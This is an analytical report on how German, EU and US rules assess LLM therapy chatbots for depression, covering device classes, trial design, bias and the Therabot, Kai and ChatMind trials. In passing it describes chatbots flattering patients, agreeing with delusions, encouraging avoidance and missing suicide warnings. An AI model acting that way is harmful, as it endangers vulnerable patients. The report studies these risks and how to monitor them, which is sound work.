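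Class I devices, which made up nearly all the applications in Broich's count, usually have no notified body. In those cases, BfArM accepts the maker's own declaration as proof of safety. EU guidance should put an LLM therapy tool in a higher class, but if its maker wrongly chooses class I, there is no notified body to object.

### What the AI Act adds

Since January 2026, DiGA applications have had to include information on compliance with the EU's AI Act, where relevant. An amending ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), added this requirement but left section 3 unchanged. The ministry had explained in its October 2025 draft that the maker only has to make a statement about the Act and that the CE mark continues to support the presumption of safety.

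At present there is not much to state, because the Act's main duties for medical software do not yet apply. These are the duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality and human oversight. They were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the timetable. The date for medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education have an earlier date, 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI has applied to new chatbots since 2 August 2026, but it does little about the five harms; Adam Raine's parents, for example, do not allege that their son mistook ChatGPT for a person.

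The AI Act's high-risk duties, when they take effect, will depend on a device's class. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) treats AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk because a notified body must assess them. Ordinary class I devices do not qualify as high-risk by this route. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the EU's legislators kept this rule in their May 2026 agreement. A maker who gets an LLM tool into class I therefore avoids both the notified body's assessment and the high-risk duties.

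The duties may also take a while to reach tools in the higher classes. Cooley notes that a type of system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, has warned that its members might need a new designation under the AI Act, and that governments have still not set up the procedure after almost two years.

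The high-risk duties might change before they apply. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would move medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of its requirements would no longer apply directly. The May agreement left devices where they were, but Parliament has yet to vote on the wider reform of device law that includes the proposal. Stephen Gilbert, who studies device regulation in Dresden, told Medical Device Network that some of the duties, such as human oversight, are too important to leave unresolved. Oversight is probably the most useful duty for an LLM therapy tool, because a clinician who reads the sessions could spot avoidance or dependence that a filter for suicidal messages would miss.

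### Does BfArM's own review add any safety?

A payment scheme has good reason to rely on device law for safety and add no requirements of its own. The EU has one set of safety rules so that a company need not prove the same thing in 27 countries. A second examination by BfArM would take time and money, and a payment authority might not be any better at it than a notified body. If the CE mark is too easy to get, the sensible remedy is to tighten its requirements, which would protect people who buy the app themselves as well as those whose insurer pays.

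BfArM sees its role as larger than that. In its contribution to the manufacturers' report for 2025, by Meskendahl and Bachmann, it describes itself as an enabler of innovation and a guarantor of quality and safety. It has some grounds for this. Makers must state who should not use their app and give BfArM free access so its staff can try it. BfArM also reads the benefit study and weighs the application as a whole, so it could turn down an app whose study showed a worrying number of patients getting worse.

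The ordinance also has a section on patient safety, which is a questionnaire that the maker fills in. In the 2020 version, the maker confirms six statements. Two concern warnings about risks and understandable error messages. Three of the other four fit a scripted app better than an LLM tool.

| What the maker confirms | Scripted app | LLM therapy tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The app makes clear before use who should not use it | The maker writes a notice | The same |
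| After critical readings or results, it points the patient to a doctor | A questionnaire score passes a limit | The tool must first recognise danger in ordinary language |
| It advises the patient to stop or change their use in a defined state | The developers define the state as a score or an answer | The developers must define it for an open conversation |
| It checks the values it receives for consistency before using them | It rejects an impossible score | There is no obvious equivalent for a sentence |

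A maker could truthfully confirm all six statements for a tool that agrees with patients' delusions. None of them covers harm from what the app says, presumably because the drafters had in mind apps whose text a clinician had approved. The closest requirement is that medical content must match generally accepted knowledge. To meet it, the maker names its guidelines, textbooks and studies, but an LLM tool can have good sources and still tell a patient to stay in bed.

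A less obvious but more useful provision is in the ordinance's data security questionnaire (2020 version). It requires the maker to list all software that it did not write itself, watch for newly discovered risks from that software, including risks to patient safety, and be able to block the app immediately if necessary. This would cover a foundation model, so the maker would have to pay attention when researchers report that the model behind its tool has started to flatter people, though it would not have to test for this.

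BfArM's review therefore adds some safety, mostly by checking who may start a conversation with the tool, what warnings they see, and what the maker can do once a problem is known. For the safety of what the tool says to the patient, BfArM relies on the CE mark. For tools in class IIa and above, this means relying on a notified body's examination of the maker's file. In class I, the maker vouches for its own product, first in the declaration behind the CE mark and again in the questionnaire. The second premise of the argument for relying on a scheme, that listing checks safety, is therefore only partly true for the higher classes and close to false for class I.

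In the United States, by contrast, when the FDA reviews a new kind of device before sale, it weighs the benefits and risks itself, so an insurer that pays only for authorised devices can rely on a public authority's judgement of both. Products in the TEMPO pilot are an exception, because Medicare can pay for them before the FDA has made that judgement.

BfArM could do more under the existing German rules. It could treat open-ended conversation with depressed patients as a justified reason under section 3, ask for the risk management file, and check whether it covers the five harms and what evidence the maker has for each control. Reading one file would take far less work than repeating the conformity assessment. A maker might object that section 3 is meant for suspicions about a particular product, not a whole technology. The objection has some force, because the ordinance normally treats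 the CE mark as sufficient, and the ministry confirmed in 2025 that this applies to AI products. An amendment requiring the file from every applicant with an LLM tool would avoid the dispute.

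## What trials the schemes require and how good they have been

BfArM relies mostly on the CE mark for an app's safety, but it does examine the maker's study of the app's positive care effect. This effect is either a medical benefit or what German law calls a patient-relevant improvement of structures and processes. Such improvements include easier access to care, better health literacy and less effort for patients and their relatives (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025, *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*). The maker of Seerose, the imaginary depression app, could therefore try to show that its users become less depressed, or that they get treatment sooner than they otherwise would.

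Makers nearly always choose the medical benefit. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 55 of the 56 apps then in the directory relied on one. One likely reason is that building a trial on some of the other categories is risky because, as Sippli and colleagues point out, BfArM's guide does not fully define them.

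Makers of class IIb apps must prove a medical benefit with a prospective study, in which researchers set up the comparison before they collect the data. This stricter rule would apply to an unsupervised LLM tool for depression, if one could enter the directory at all.

### What the German rules demand

For classes I and IIa, the study must be quantitative and comparative, but the maker can use existing data. Dietzel, in a journal from the research institute of the AOK insurers, notes that the ordinance even allows a retrospective study that compares patients with themselves, which falls short of the usual scientific standard. According to IGES's *Study Design and Real World Data*, however, the maker may not just follow one group of users and report that they improved.

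The comparison group can get another treatment, usual care without the app, or nothing. RegDesk, which sells regulatory information to device makers, explains that the choice must reflect the care patients would receive. If people with mild depression typically wait months for a therapist, a waiting-list group is a legitimate comparison. The maker chooses the comparison and the outcomes, whereas for a new drug a public committee sets both in advance.

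Makers must run the study in Germany or show that results from abroad apply to German care. They must also enter the study in a public register and publish the results within 12 months of a permanent listing. They send BfArM the detailed study plan but need not publish it (Schmitz, Kueppers and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Health Applications (DiGA) for Treating Depression and Generalized Anxiety Disorder*). Since the January 2026 amendment, they must also record how long and how often participants use the app, which should help readers tell an app that doesn't work from one that people stopped using.

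Finally, the maker must prove the effect for each group of patients it wants to treat, defined by diagnosis codes. *Evidence requirements of permanently listed digital health applications (DiGA) and their implementation* (Mäder, Timpel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the maker of Selfapy's depression course applied for nine diagnoses and could prove an effect for two. BfArM approved a back pain app for 20 of the 45 diagnoses its maker had applied for. It listed zanadio, a weight-loss app, only for women, because too few men had taken part in the trial.

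### Twenty-three trials and their weaknesses

Sippli and colleagues reviewed all the approval studies they could find for apps permanently listed in March 2024, a total of 23 studies for 21 apps. Thirteen of the studies concerned mental health. All 23 were randomised trials, which is more than the rules require. The trials had between 56 and 1,245 participants, with a mean of 321, and treatment lasted 3.8 months on average. Every trial found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, usually a medium or large one.

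That unbroken record is less impressive than it looks, because apps that fail their trials don't get a permanent listing, and those trials stay unpublished. The four trials of depression apps tested three products, all online courses that draw on CBT, and their results show how far similar products can differ. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. With an effect of 0.4, the average user ends up better off than about 65% of the comparison group, and with an effect of 1.5, about 93%.

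| App and trial size | Comparison group | Effect | Missing at the end (app / comparison) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deprexis, 1,013 people | Usual care, app after 6 months | 0.39 | 22% / 21% |
| Deprexis, 163 people | Usual care, app after 6 months | 0.57 | 22% / 14% |
| Novego, 303 people | Usual care, app after 6 months | 0.30 | 31% / 25% |
| Selfapy without therapist calls, 250 of 401 people | Mindfulness exercises by email, app after 6 months | 1.47 | 23% / 47% |

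Selfapy's effect is nearly four times the one in the largest Deprexis trial, even though its comparison group got some exercises. But nearly half of that group had dropped out by the final measurement. If the people who felt better were the ones who left, the remaining group would look worse than it should, and the app would look better. We can't tell from the table whether this happened, but the dropout is a reason to trust the trial of 1,013 people more.

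Across all 23 trials, drop-out averaged 21.7% among app users and 11.8% in the comparison groups. Sippli and colleagues assessed such problems with RoB 2, a standard tool for judging the risk that a trial's design or reporting has distorted its result. They rated all 23 trials as high risk overall. For the 22 trials that assigned patients individually, the ratings by type of problem were:

| Possible source of bias | Low risk | Some concerns | High risk |
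| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Missing outcome data | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Selective reporting | 8 | 9 | 5 |

The remaining trial, of a back pain app, assigned patients in clusters and had flaws in three of the five areas.

The overall rating is harsher than the details justify. A trial is rated high risk overall if it is high risk in any one area. Trials that ask patients how they feel when they know which group they are in are almost automatically rated high risk on measurement, and Sippli and colleagues themselves question whether that is always fair. The 14 trials rated high risk for missing data are more worrying, because those who ran them could have tested whether the people who left would have changed the result.

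Zapp and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 16 publications about the evidence for permanently listed apps. In one, 29 of 39 randomised trials had no blinding or did not mention it. Another found that only 37% of makers linked to the full text of their study in the directory, and 9% made the study protocol public. Many of the publications examined the same trials, so their findings are not independent. The publications also stop at the end of 2024, and newer trials may be better, although Sippli and colleagues saw no systematic improvement over the years they covered.

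BfArM does not publish its assessments of the studies. In a foreword to the manufacturers' report by Meskendahl and Bachmann, its president, Broich, calls the German system successful and internationally respected, and cites the review by Sippli and colleagues. The review partly supports him, since makers have consistently run randomised trials even though the law required less. It gives much less support to claims about the size of the benefits.

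### Why waiting lists and self-ratings inflate effects

In Seerose's imaginary trial, people who used the app improved by six points and people without it, who could well have been on a waiting list, improved by two, a difference of four points. But the app's users also knew they were getting treatment, expected it to help, and had something to do every day. If a third group had used a convincing imitation with no therapy in it and improved by four points, the therapy itself would have added only two points.

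A waiting list can also make the comparison group do worse than it otherwise would. People promised an app in six months have a reason to put off looking for other help, and may be disappointed that they have to wait. Toshi Furukawa and colleagues found signs of this in a 2014 analysis of trials of CBT for depression. Patients on waiting lists were less likely to recover than patients who received no treatment and no promise of it, although the comparison was largely indirect because few trials included both groups.

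Self-rated outcomes add to the problem. A patient who likes an app after using it for three months may answer "How often have you felt down?" slightly more favourably than someone who is still waiting. In Sippli and colleagues' review, patients rated themselves on all but one of the main outcomes. Trials still need these questionnaires, because only patients can report how they feel, but they can add an interview by a clinician who doesn't know which group the patient was in, or a count of days off work.

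This bias could well be larger for an LLM tool. Unlike a scripted course, an LLM tool can recall details of a patient's life and offer personal praise, which may make the patient reluctant to give it a poor score. Flattery could therefore improve patients' self-ratings even though it makes the therapy worse. The results would be even harder to interpret if the tool asked the questions itself.

### What the trials recorded about harm

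The published reviews contain little about patients who got worse. Sippli and colleagues counted 29 main outcomes in the 23 trials, none of which concerned patient safety, and 120 secondary outcomes, two of which did. A trial can log a suicide attempt as an adverse event without making safety one of its outcomes, so these figures do not show that the researchers ignored harm. But the review does not count adverse events or patients who deteriorated. Zapp and colleagues sorted the criticisms in their 16 publications under 12 headings, from blinding to sample size, and none was harm.

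Drop-out makes the gap worse. At the average drop-out rate, about 22 of 100 Seerose users would be missing at the end. That is nearly three times the eight who got markedly worse in the earlier example, and people upset by the app could well be among them.

Better evidence comes from outside the German scheme, and it is reassuring about scripted programmes. In 2018, Eirini Karyotaki and colleagues pooled individual patients' data from trials of self-guided internet CBT for depression and found that 5.8% of users deteriorated, against 9.1% of controls. This shows that researchers can measure deterioration with the questionnaires they already use. The results provide little evidence about the safety of LLM tools, whose replies no clinician has approved beforehand.

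Most of the German trials were also too small to show reliably whether a tool increases deterioration. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from 5% to 10%, a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group. Only one of the 13 mental health trials, the larger Deprexis trial, enrolled that many, and it lost about a fifth of them before the final measurement. The third premise of the argument for relying on a scheme is that evidence before listing reveals serious harms. A trial of the usual German size would probably detect harm to a quarter of a tool's users, but it could easily miss a doubling of the deterioration rate.

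Some of this would be easy to fix. BfArM could require every maker to report how many patients in each group got worse by a set amount, how many had serious adverse events, and why people left. The guide already asks for drop-out rates and reasons. Sippli and colleagues recommend a standard set of outcomes for depression and anxiety trials, which includes side effects of treatment. These changes wouldn't make each trial larger, but they would let reviewers pool results across trials.

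### How American trials of scripted apps compare

The FDA expects a stricter comparison. In its briefing paper for the November 2025 meeting, the FDA explains that trials typically compare the app with a sham or an active control, because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo. Apart from the therapy, a sham app should match the real one in everything, including its look and the time people spend on it, so that patients can't tell which they have. The FDA also wants someone independent to check the blinding before the main trial starts.

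In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app that people with depression use alongside antidepressants. In a trial of 386 people, those using Rejoyn improved by about nine points on a 60-point scale, while those using a sham app, which gave them a memory task, improved by about seven. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on which participants the analysis included. Rejoyn might have seemed far more effective if the trial had compared it with a waiting list instead of a sham.

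The FDA authorised reSET, an app for substance use disorders, in 2017 without a trial against a sham app. Instead, 399 patients received 12 weeks of either ordinary treatment or a version in which the app replaced some of the counselling. About 40% of the app group stayed abstinent, compared with about 18% of the others. Patients knew which group they were in, but urine tests helped to check what they reported, so their opinion of the app could bias this result less than it could bias a mood questionnaire.

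In the United States, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers that the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence. The FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices by November 2025, so there are few trials to judge its system by.

Researchers disagree about whether sham apps are suitable controls in trials of therapy apps. Zapp and colleagues would like to see more of them, though they accept that comparison with standard care is sometimes more useful. Sippli and colleagues think a sham app would be difficult to build and probably inadequate as a method. A sham is even harder to build for an LLM tool, because removing the CBT would still leave a friendly chatbot, and for a lonely person the friendly conversation may be part of the treatment. The sham would also need its own safeguards, because patients may tell it that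 they are suicidal.

A general-purpose chatbot with ordinary crisis safeguards might be a better comparison. Many patients would use one anyway, so it comes close to the German idea of real care. Insurers would also learn whether the prescribed tool is any better than the one patients can already get free, which matters to them.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The advisers agreed that a waiting list was not a good enough comparison for the FDA's hypothetical prescribed tool. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, had already raised the issue with Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers. He pressed her about how many of the studies in the institute's evaluations had relied on waiting lists or inactive controls, and she agreed that the concern was valid.

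The FDA's *Brief Summary on the topic Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the committee also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and to measure patients' daily functioning as well as their PHQ-9 scores. The committee wanted makers to start with clinician oversight and reduce it in steps. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the statistical analysis should account for adverse events. For a version sold without a prescription, the committee asked for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period.

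The most distinctive request was for the rate of false negatives in safety events, meaning the share of dangerous moments that the tool misses. Suppose 300 patients have 12,000 conversations during a trial and hint at suicide in 60 of them. If the tool detects 51, its false-negative rate is 15%. The maker's alarm log would contain only those 51. To find the other nine, people would have to read the conversations the tool did not flag, or at least a large random sample of them. This is feasible. Nicholas Jacobson told the committee that his team at Dartmouth monitored every message in its trial of Therabot, an LLM tool.

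None of the 23 German trials had to measure how often the app missed warnings that a patient was in danger, because a scripted app detects danger only through a fixed questionnaire score, if at all. For an LLM tool, this rate may be the most useful safety figure a trial can produce. Missed warnings are far more common than suicides, so a trial of a few hundred people can estimate how often they occur even when it is much too small to estimate the suicide rate.

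Two of the committee's wishes conflict. A trial with few exclusions includes people with severe depression, several diagnoses or a history of suicide attempts, who most need a clinician's supervision. But if clinicians step in whenever a conversation goes wrong, the trial measures the combined effect of the tool and the clinicians. A good result would then justify listing a supervised service, but would not show that patients are safe using the tool alone at home. Starting with supervision and reducing it in steps is a sensible solution, provided that the maker measures outcomes again at the last step and the authority lists the tool only with a level of supervision that the maker has tested.

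Patricia Areán, a clinical psychologist who formerly directed a division of the National Institute of Mental Health, told the committee about a similar sequence. A maker would first show that the chatbot can safely affect the problem it targets, then run an efficacy trial, and finally test it in more ordinary conditions with patients who have several disorders. Experts would check throughout whether the dialogue still followed the intended therapy. If the chatbot began to use a new therapeutic strategy, she said, that strategy would need a separate trial.

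### Which rules assume a product that stays the same

Much of the German approach suits LLM tools. They need a comparison group as much as scripted apps do. The rule about trial location may matter more for them, because an LLM that detects a veiled threat of suicide in English might miss it in German, whereas a clinician can check a translated script line by line. The registration and publication rules are just as useful for LLM tools, and makers should also have to publish the study plan.

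The rule that ties proof to diagnosis codes is harder to apply to LLM tools. Selfapy's maker wrote the content of its course, so it could limit the course to the two diagnoses for which it had proof. But a patient with depression can talk to an LLM tool about panic attacks or drinking, and the tool will probably respond. The maker can instruct the tool to decline, but the trial should then test whether it does.

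Other rules depend on the app in the directory being the same as the app tested in the trial. The oldest trial in Sippli and colleagues' review began in August 2012, eight years before German doctors could prescribe an app. That gap may not matter for a course whose text has barely changed. But even two years is a long time for an LLM tool, because the foundation model used in the trial may be retired before the results are published. A retrospective study may also use records that combine conversations from several versions of the model. If an early version harmed people and a later one helped them, the average result could look acceptable while being inaccurate for both versions.

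The simplest remedy is to keep the model, instructions and filters unchanged during the trial. A maker who can't do that should record which version each participant used, and when, and report results and harms separately for each version. Each version would then have fewer participants, so a maker who updates the tool often would need a much larger trial to produce equally strong evidence.

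## What trials of LLM therapy tools have found

In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published what the college calls the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Its users improved a great deal. Some later trials were larger or used tougher comparisons, and the average benefit across trials is much smaller than in the Dartmouth trial. Researchers in these trials recorded symptoms in far more detail than harm, which is a problem for any approval scheme that relies on their results.

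### The Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson and Michael Heinz began work on the chatbot Therabot in 2019. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch. But Jacobson told the journalist Stephanie Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the trial had used Falcon and Llama 2, two models with publicly available weights. He said the team had trained them further on therapy conversations written or checked by experts. Jacobson's account is more specific and fits the published paper, which describes a fine-tuned model.

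The trial ran from March to August 2024 with 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal of the trial, gives the main results.

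| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in depression (PHQ-9 points), Therabot / waiting list | 6.1 / 2.6 | 7.9 / 4.2 |
| Effect on anxiety (standard deviations) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Effect on weight concerns (standard deviations) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These effects are large but imprecise. The effect on anxiety at four weeks could plausibly lie between 0.38 and 1.30. Only seven people dropped out, far fewer than in most of the German trials. However, comparing the app with a waiting list probably made it look more effective than it is, and about 27% of participants were also receiving other treatment. Dartmouth, which built Therabot, paid for the trial.

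Staff monitored every message to and from Therabot in near real time, and software classified the risk in what users wrote. When the software detected an acute danger, it paged the research team, and the app flashed a red button and showed the user whom to call. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Therabot is based at this center, which is part of Dartmouth. Neither the center's summary nor the outside appraisal gives the number of users who got worse.

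Staff stepped in 28 times, or about once for every four people who received Therabot. Corrections were rare relative to the number of replies, though. Participants who used Therabot sent 260 messages each on average, or about 26,000 in all, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000 if Therabot answered each message once.

### Kai and a group therapy that did not help anxiety

In the largest trial so far, Anat Shoshani and colleagues tested Kai, a chatbot from the company Kai.ai, on 995 distressed university students in Israel (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, 2026). Students used Kai for 12 weeks, attended weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or were put on a waiting list.

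ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy did, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Kai's advantage over the waiting list was almost the same, at 2.15 points, so students in group therapy did no better on anxiety than those who were waiting. The comparison with group therapy is therefore no stronger evidence that Kai reduces anxiety than the comparison with the waiting list. For depression, Kai and group therapy had similar results.

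The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists no outside funding. But Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, so the trial was not independent of the company. A related paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, describes 977 students, 329 of whom received the AI, and may cover largely the same people as the trial. Only 64% of the students completed the assessment at three months.

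The registry entry lists no outcome that measures harm, except possibly the students' intention to seek help elsewhere. The researchers predicted that Kai's users would become less inclined to seek traditional therapy. That would be a good result for students who have recovered, but for those who still need treatment it would be the fifth harm described earlier, delay in getting human care. A trial should therefore report the two groups separately.

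### Smaller trials and the average effect

Kuta, Novak and colleagues compared a therapy tool with a free general-purpose chatbot in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026). They gave 44 people ChatMind, an app that uses an LLM to deliver a short, goal-focused form of therapy, and asked 60 others to talk to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. A third group of 43 received no treatment. After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by nearly half a standard deviation more in each chatbot group than in the untreated group. ChatMind was not significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure.

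The trial doesn't prove that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect a very large effect, of 1.24 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a modest advantage for either. Only 39% of ChatMind's users completed all nine sessions, against 62% of ChatGPT's. The researchers reported no adverse events, but the participants were not in psychiatric treatment when the trial began.

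Human helpers have not always done better than software. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared CBT from an AI with CBT from peer counsellors. Anxiety fell in both groups, but in the main analysis neither group improved significantly more than people who received no treatment. The peer counsellors did better in a second analysis limited to people who finished the course.

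Two smaller studies examined how chatbots talk as well as their effects. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen empathetically, or a waiting list. The version instructed to listen empathetically matched the women's language more closely, and closer matching was associated with larger improvements. Campellone (2025) reported an exploratory trial, run by Woebot's maker, of a generative version of its chatbot, with an emphasis on users' experience and safety.

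Yesil (2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*) reports that in the longest study, access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. Shroff (2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*) describes the product as a health chatbot, so the result may be weak evidence about tools designed to deliver therapy.

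*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that pooled 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The average effect on depression was 0.21 standard deviations, which would leave the average user better off than about 58% of the comparison group. Under a stricter statistical method, that effect could have been due to chance. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, few followed people for more than three months, and most provided little information about safety. A separate meta-analysis of ten trials, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, also found a small benefit for depression and none for anxiety.

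The average across 20 different products is a reason to want a second trial of Therabot before believing the size of the first result. But Therabot may really be better than most, and BfArM can't tell from an average whether a particular tool works.

### Would these trials satisfy the German rules?

The Therabot trial would probably meet the German requirements for study design. It was prospective, publicly registered and published, and it had a comparison group. Its waiting-list control group would be acceptable if patients in Germany would otherwise be waiting for treatment too. The trials' choice of participants is a greater difficulty, because a DiGA must prove its effect for specific diagnoses.

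| Trial | Participants | Main obstacle under the German rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therabot | American adults above the cut-offs on symptom questionnaires | Questionnaires in place of diagnoses; results must apply to German care |
| Kai | Israeli students with mild to moderate distress | No diagnosis required; also needs to show that results apply to Germany |
| ChatMind | English-speaking adults not in psychiatric treatment | No diagnosis required; small trial, mixed results |
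| AI against peer counsellors | Young adults with anxiety symptoms | No proven advantage over no treatment |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the eating disorder group in the Therabot trial as people diagnosed with an eating disorder. A later review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, points out that they were at high risk but did not have an established disorder. The group's results may be useful for prevention, but they could not support a listing for anorexia or bulimia.

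Another, smaller problem with the Kai trial is that its researchers registered it on 12 May 2025, two days after they began enrolling students. The delay is short, but registration is supposed to commit researchers to their outcome measures before anyone has seen data.

A maker could overcome most of these obstacles by repeating the Therabot trial with diagnosed patients in Germany, and this might well earn the tool a listing for depression. Whether the trial would also show that the tool is safe depends on details that the German study rules largely leave to the maker, beginning with how closely staff watch the conversations.

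### The model alone, or the model with people watching

Staff in the Therabot trial checked the chatbot's replies after it had sent them, so patients saw any inappropriate reply before anyone could correct it. The trial therefore tested the model's unedited replies, but not how patients would fare without help from staff. If a patient wrote about suicide and a researcher telephoned an hour later, the patient's recovery would be partly due to that call.

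The other trials had less supervision of this kind.

| Tool | What happened when a user seemed to be in danger |
| --- | --- |
| Therabot | Software alerted the researchers, who were also monitoring all messages |
| Kai | Software alerted a human support team, on call day and night |
| ChatMind | Software sent the user to a national helpline |
| ChatGPT, in the ChatMind trial | ChatGPT's own safeguards applied |

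The description of Kai's support team comes from a university press release on EurekAlert!, which calls the arrangement a hybrid model. Such a team can help only when the software alerts it. It would not notice a chatbot encouraging a student to avoid lectures, or a suicidal message that the software fails to flag. The ChatMind trial comes closest to testing an LLM tool on its own, but it included only 44 people and lasted only three weeks.

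Dartmouth's level of supervision would be hard to keep up after a listing. If 12,000 patients a year, about the average for a listed DiGA, used Therabot as the trial participants did, they would send about three million messages. At the trial's rates, staff would have to make about 1,700 safety contacts and 1,500 corrections. Staff could manage these interventions, at around nine a day, but reading all the messages to find the inappropriate replies would be impractical unless software did most of it.

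Jacobson plans to rely more on software in future trials because he sees the purpose of such a tool as reaching people who have no therapist. But each reduction in supervision, even in the gradual steps that the FDA's advisers wanted, creates a somewhat different treatment. The FDA suggests that autonomous mental health devices may need different evaluation from those with a human in the loop. Heinz said when the trial was published that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

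If the maker proved its benefit with a team on call, the insurer should therefore be paying for the app and the team.

### What a trial without serious events can rule out

Therabot had 106 users, too few to show that suicide attempts and other serious harms are very rare, even if none had occurred among them.

If the true rate of an event is *p*, the chance that none of *n* independent users experiences it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no events, taken as the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for *p* gives a little under 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

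| Users without a serious event | Upper bound on the rate | Equivalent among 12,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44 (ChatMind) | 6.8% | 820 |
| 106 (Therabot) | 2.8% | 340 |
| 329 (the AI group in the related Kai paper) | 0.9% | 110 |
| 3,000 (hypothetical) | 0.1% | 12 |

The true rate is probably far below these bounds, but the trials cannot distinguish a tool that seriously harms nobody from one that seriously harms one user in 200. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users without an event, 28 times as many as received Therabot. If one event occurred, it would take about 4,700.

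In some ways, these figures make the trials look more reassuring than they are. The bound covers only the time researchers followed the users. A DiGA prescription commonly lasts 90 days, and if the risk stayed constant, Therabot's upper bound of 2.8% over eight weeks would become about 4.5% over 90 days. People who drop out count only if the researchers find out what happened to them, and in the related Kai paper, a third of the students did not complete the final assessment.

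Among 3,000 patients with depression, some would probably have serious events even if the tool were perfectly safe, so researchers would also need a comparison group. If 1 in 1,000 people in that group had a serious event and the tool doubled the risk, a trial would need roughly 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No maker will run a trial that large before listing, and it would be unreasonable for BfArM to ask for one.

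Combining the existing trials also cannot provide a large enough sample to judge the safety of any one tool. Pooling 20 trials may show how LLM tools perform on average, but the absence of suicides among ChatMind's users is not evidence about Therabot's safety, because Therabot has a different model, training and safeguards.

### Does a successful trial make a tool safe to list?

The case for listing a tool like Therabot after a good trial is roughly that its users improved more than people who went without it, and that the trained staff who monitored its replies found few bad ones and would have seen serious harm if it were common. On this reasoning, a patient who is prescribed the tool should fare about as well as a trial participant did, and better than a patient who gets nothing.

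This argument is fairly good for common harms. Staff who monitor 26,000 messages would notice a chatbot that regularly agreed with delusions or ignored talk of suicide, if its users raised these subjects. The weak step is the last one, because the patients who get a listed tool will differ from the trial participants and use it for longer.

The trials of Therabot, Kai and ChatMind all excluded people whom doctors would be likely to see. Therabot's trial did not accept people in treatment for active suicidality, or people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to DecenTrialz's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Kai's researchers excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, in psychotherapy or on psychiatric medication. ChatMind's excluded people in treatment for any psychiatric condition, which would rule out many of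 the patients to whom a German psychotherapist might prescribe an app.

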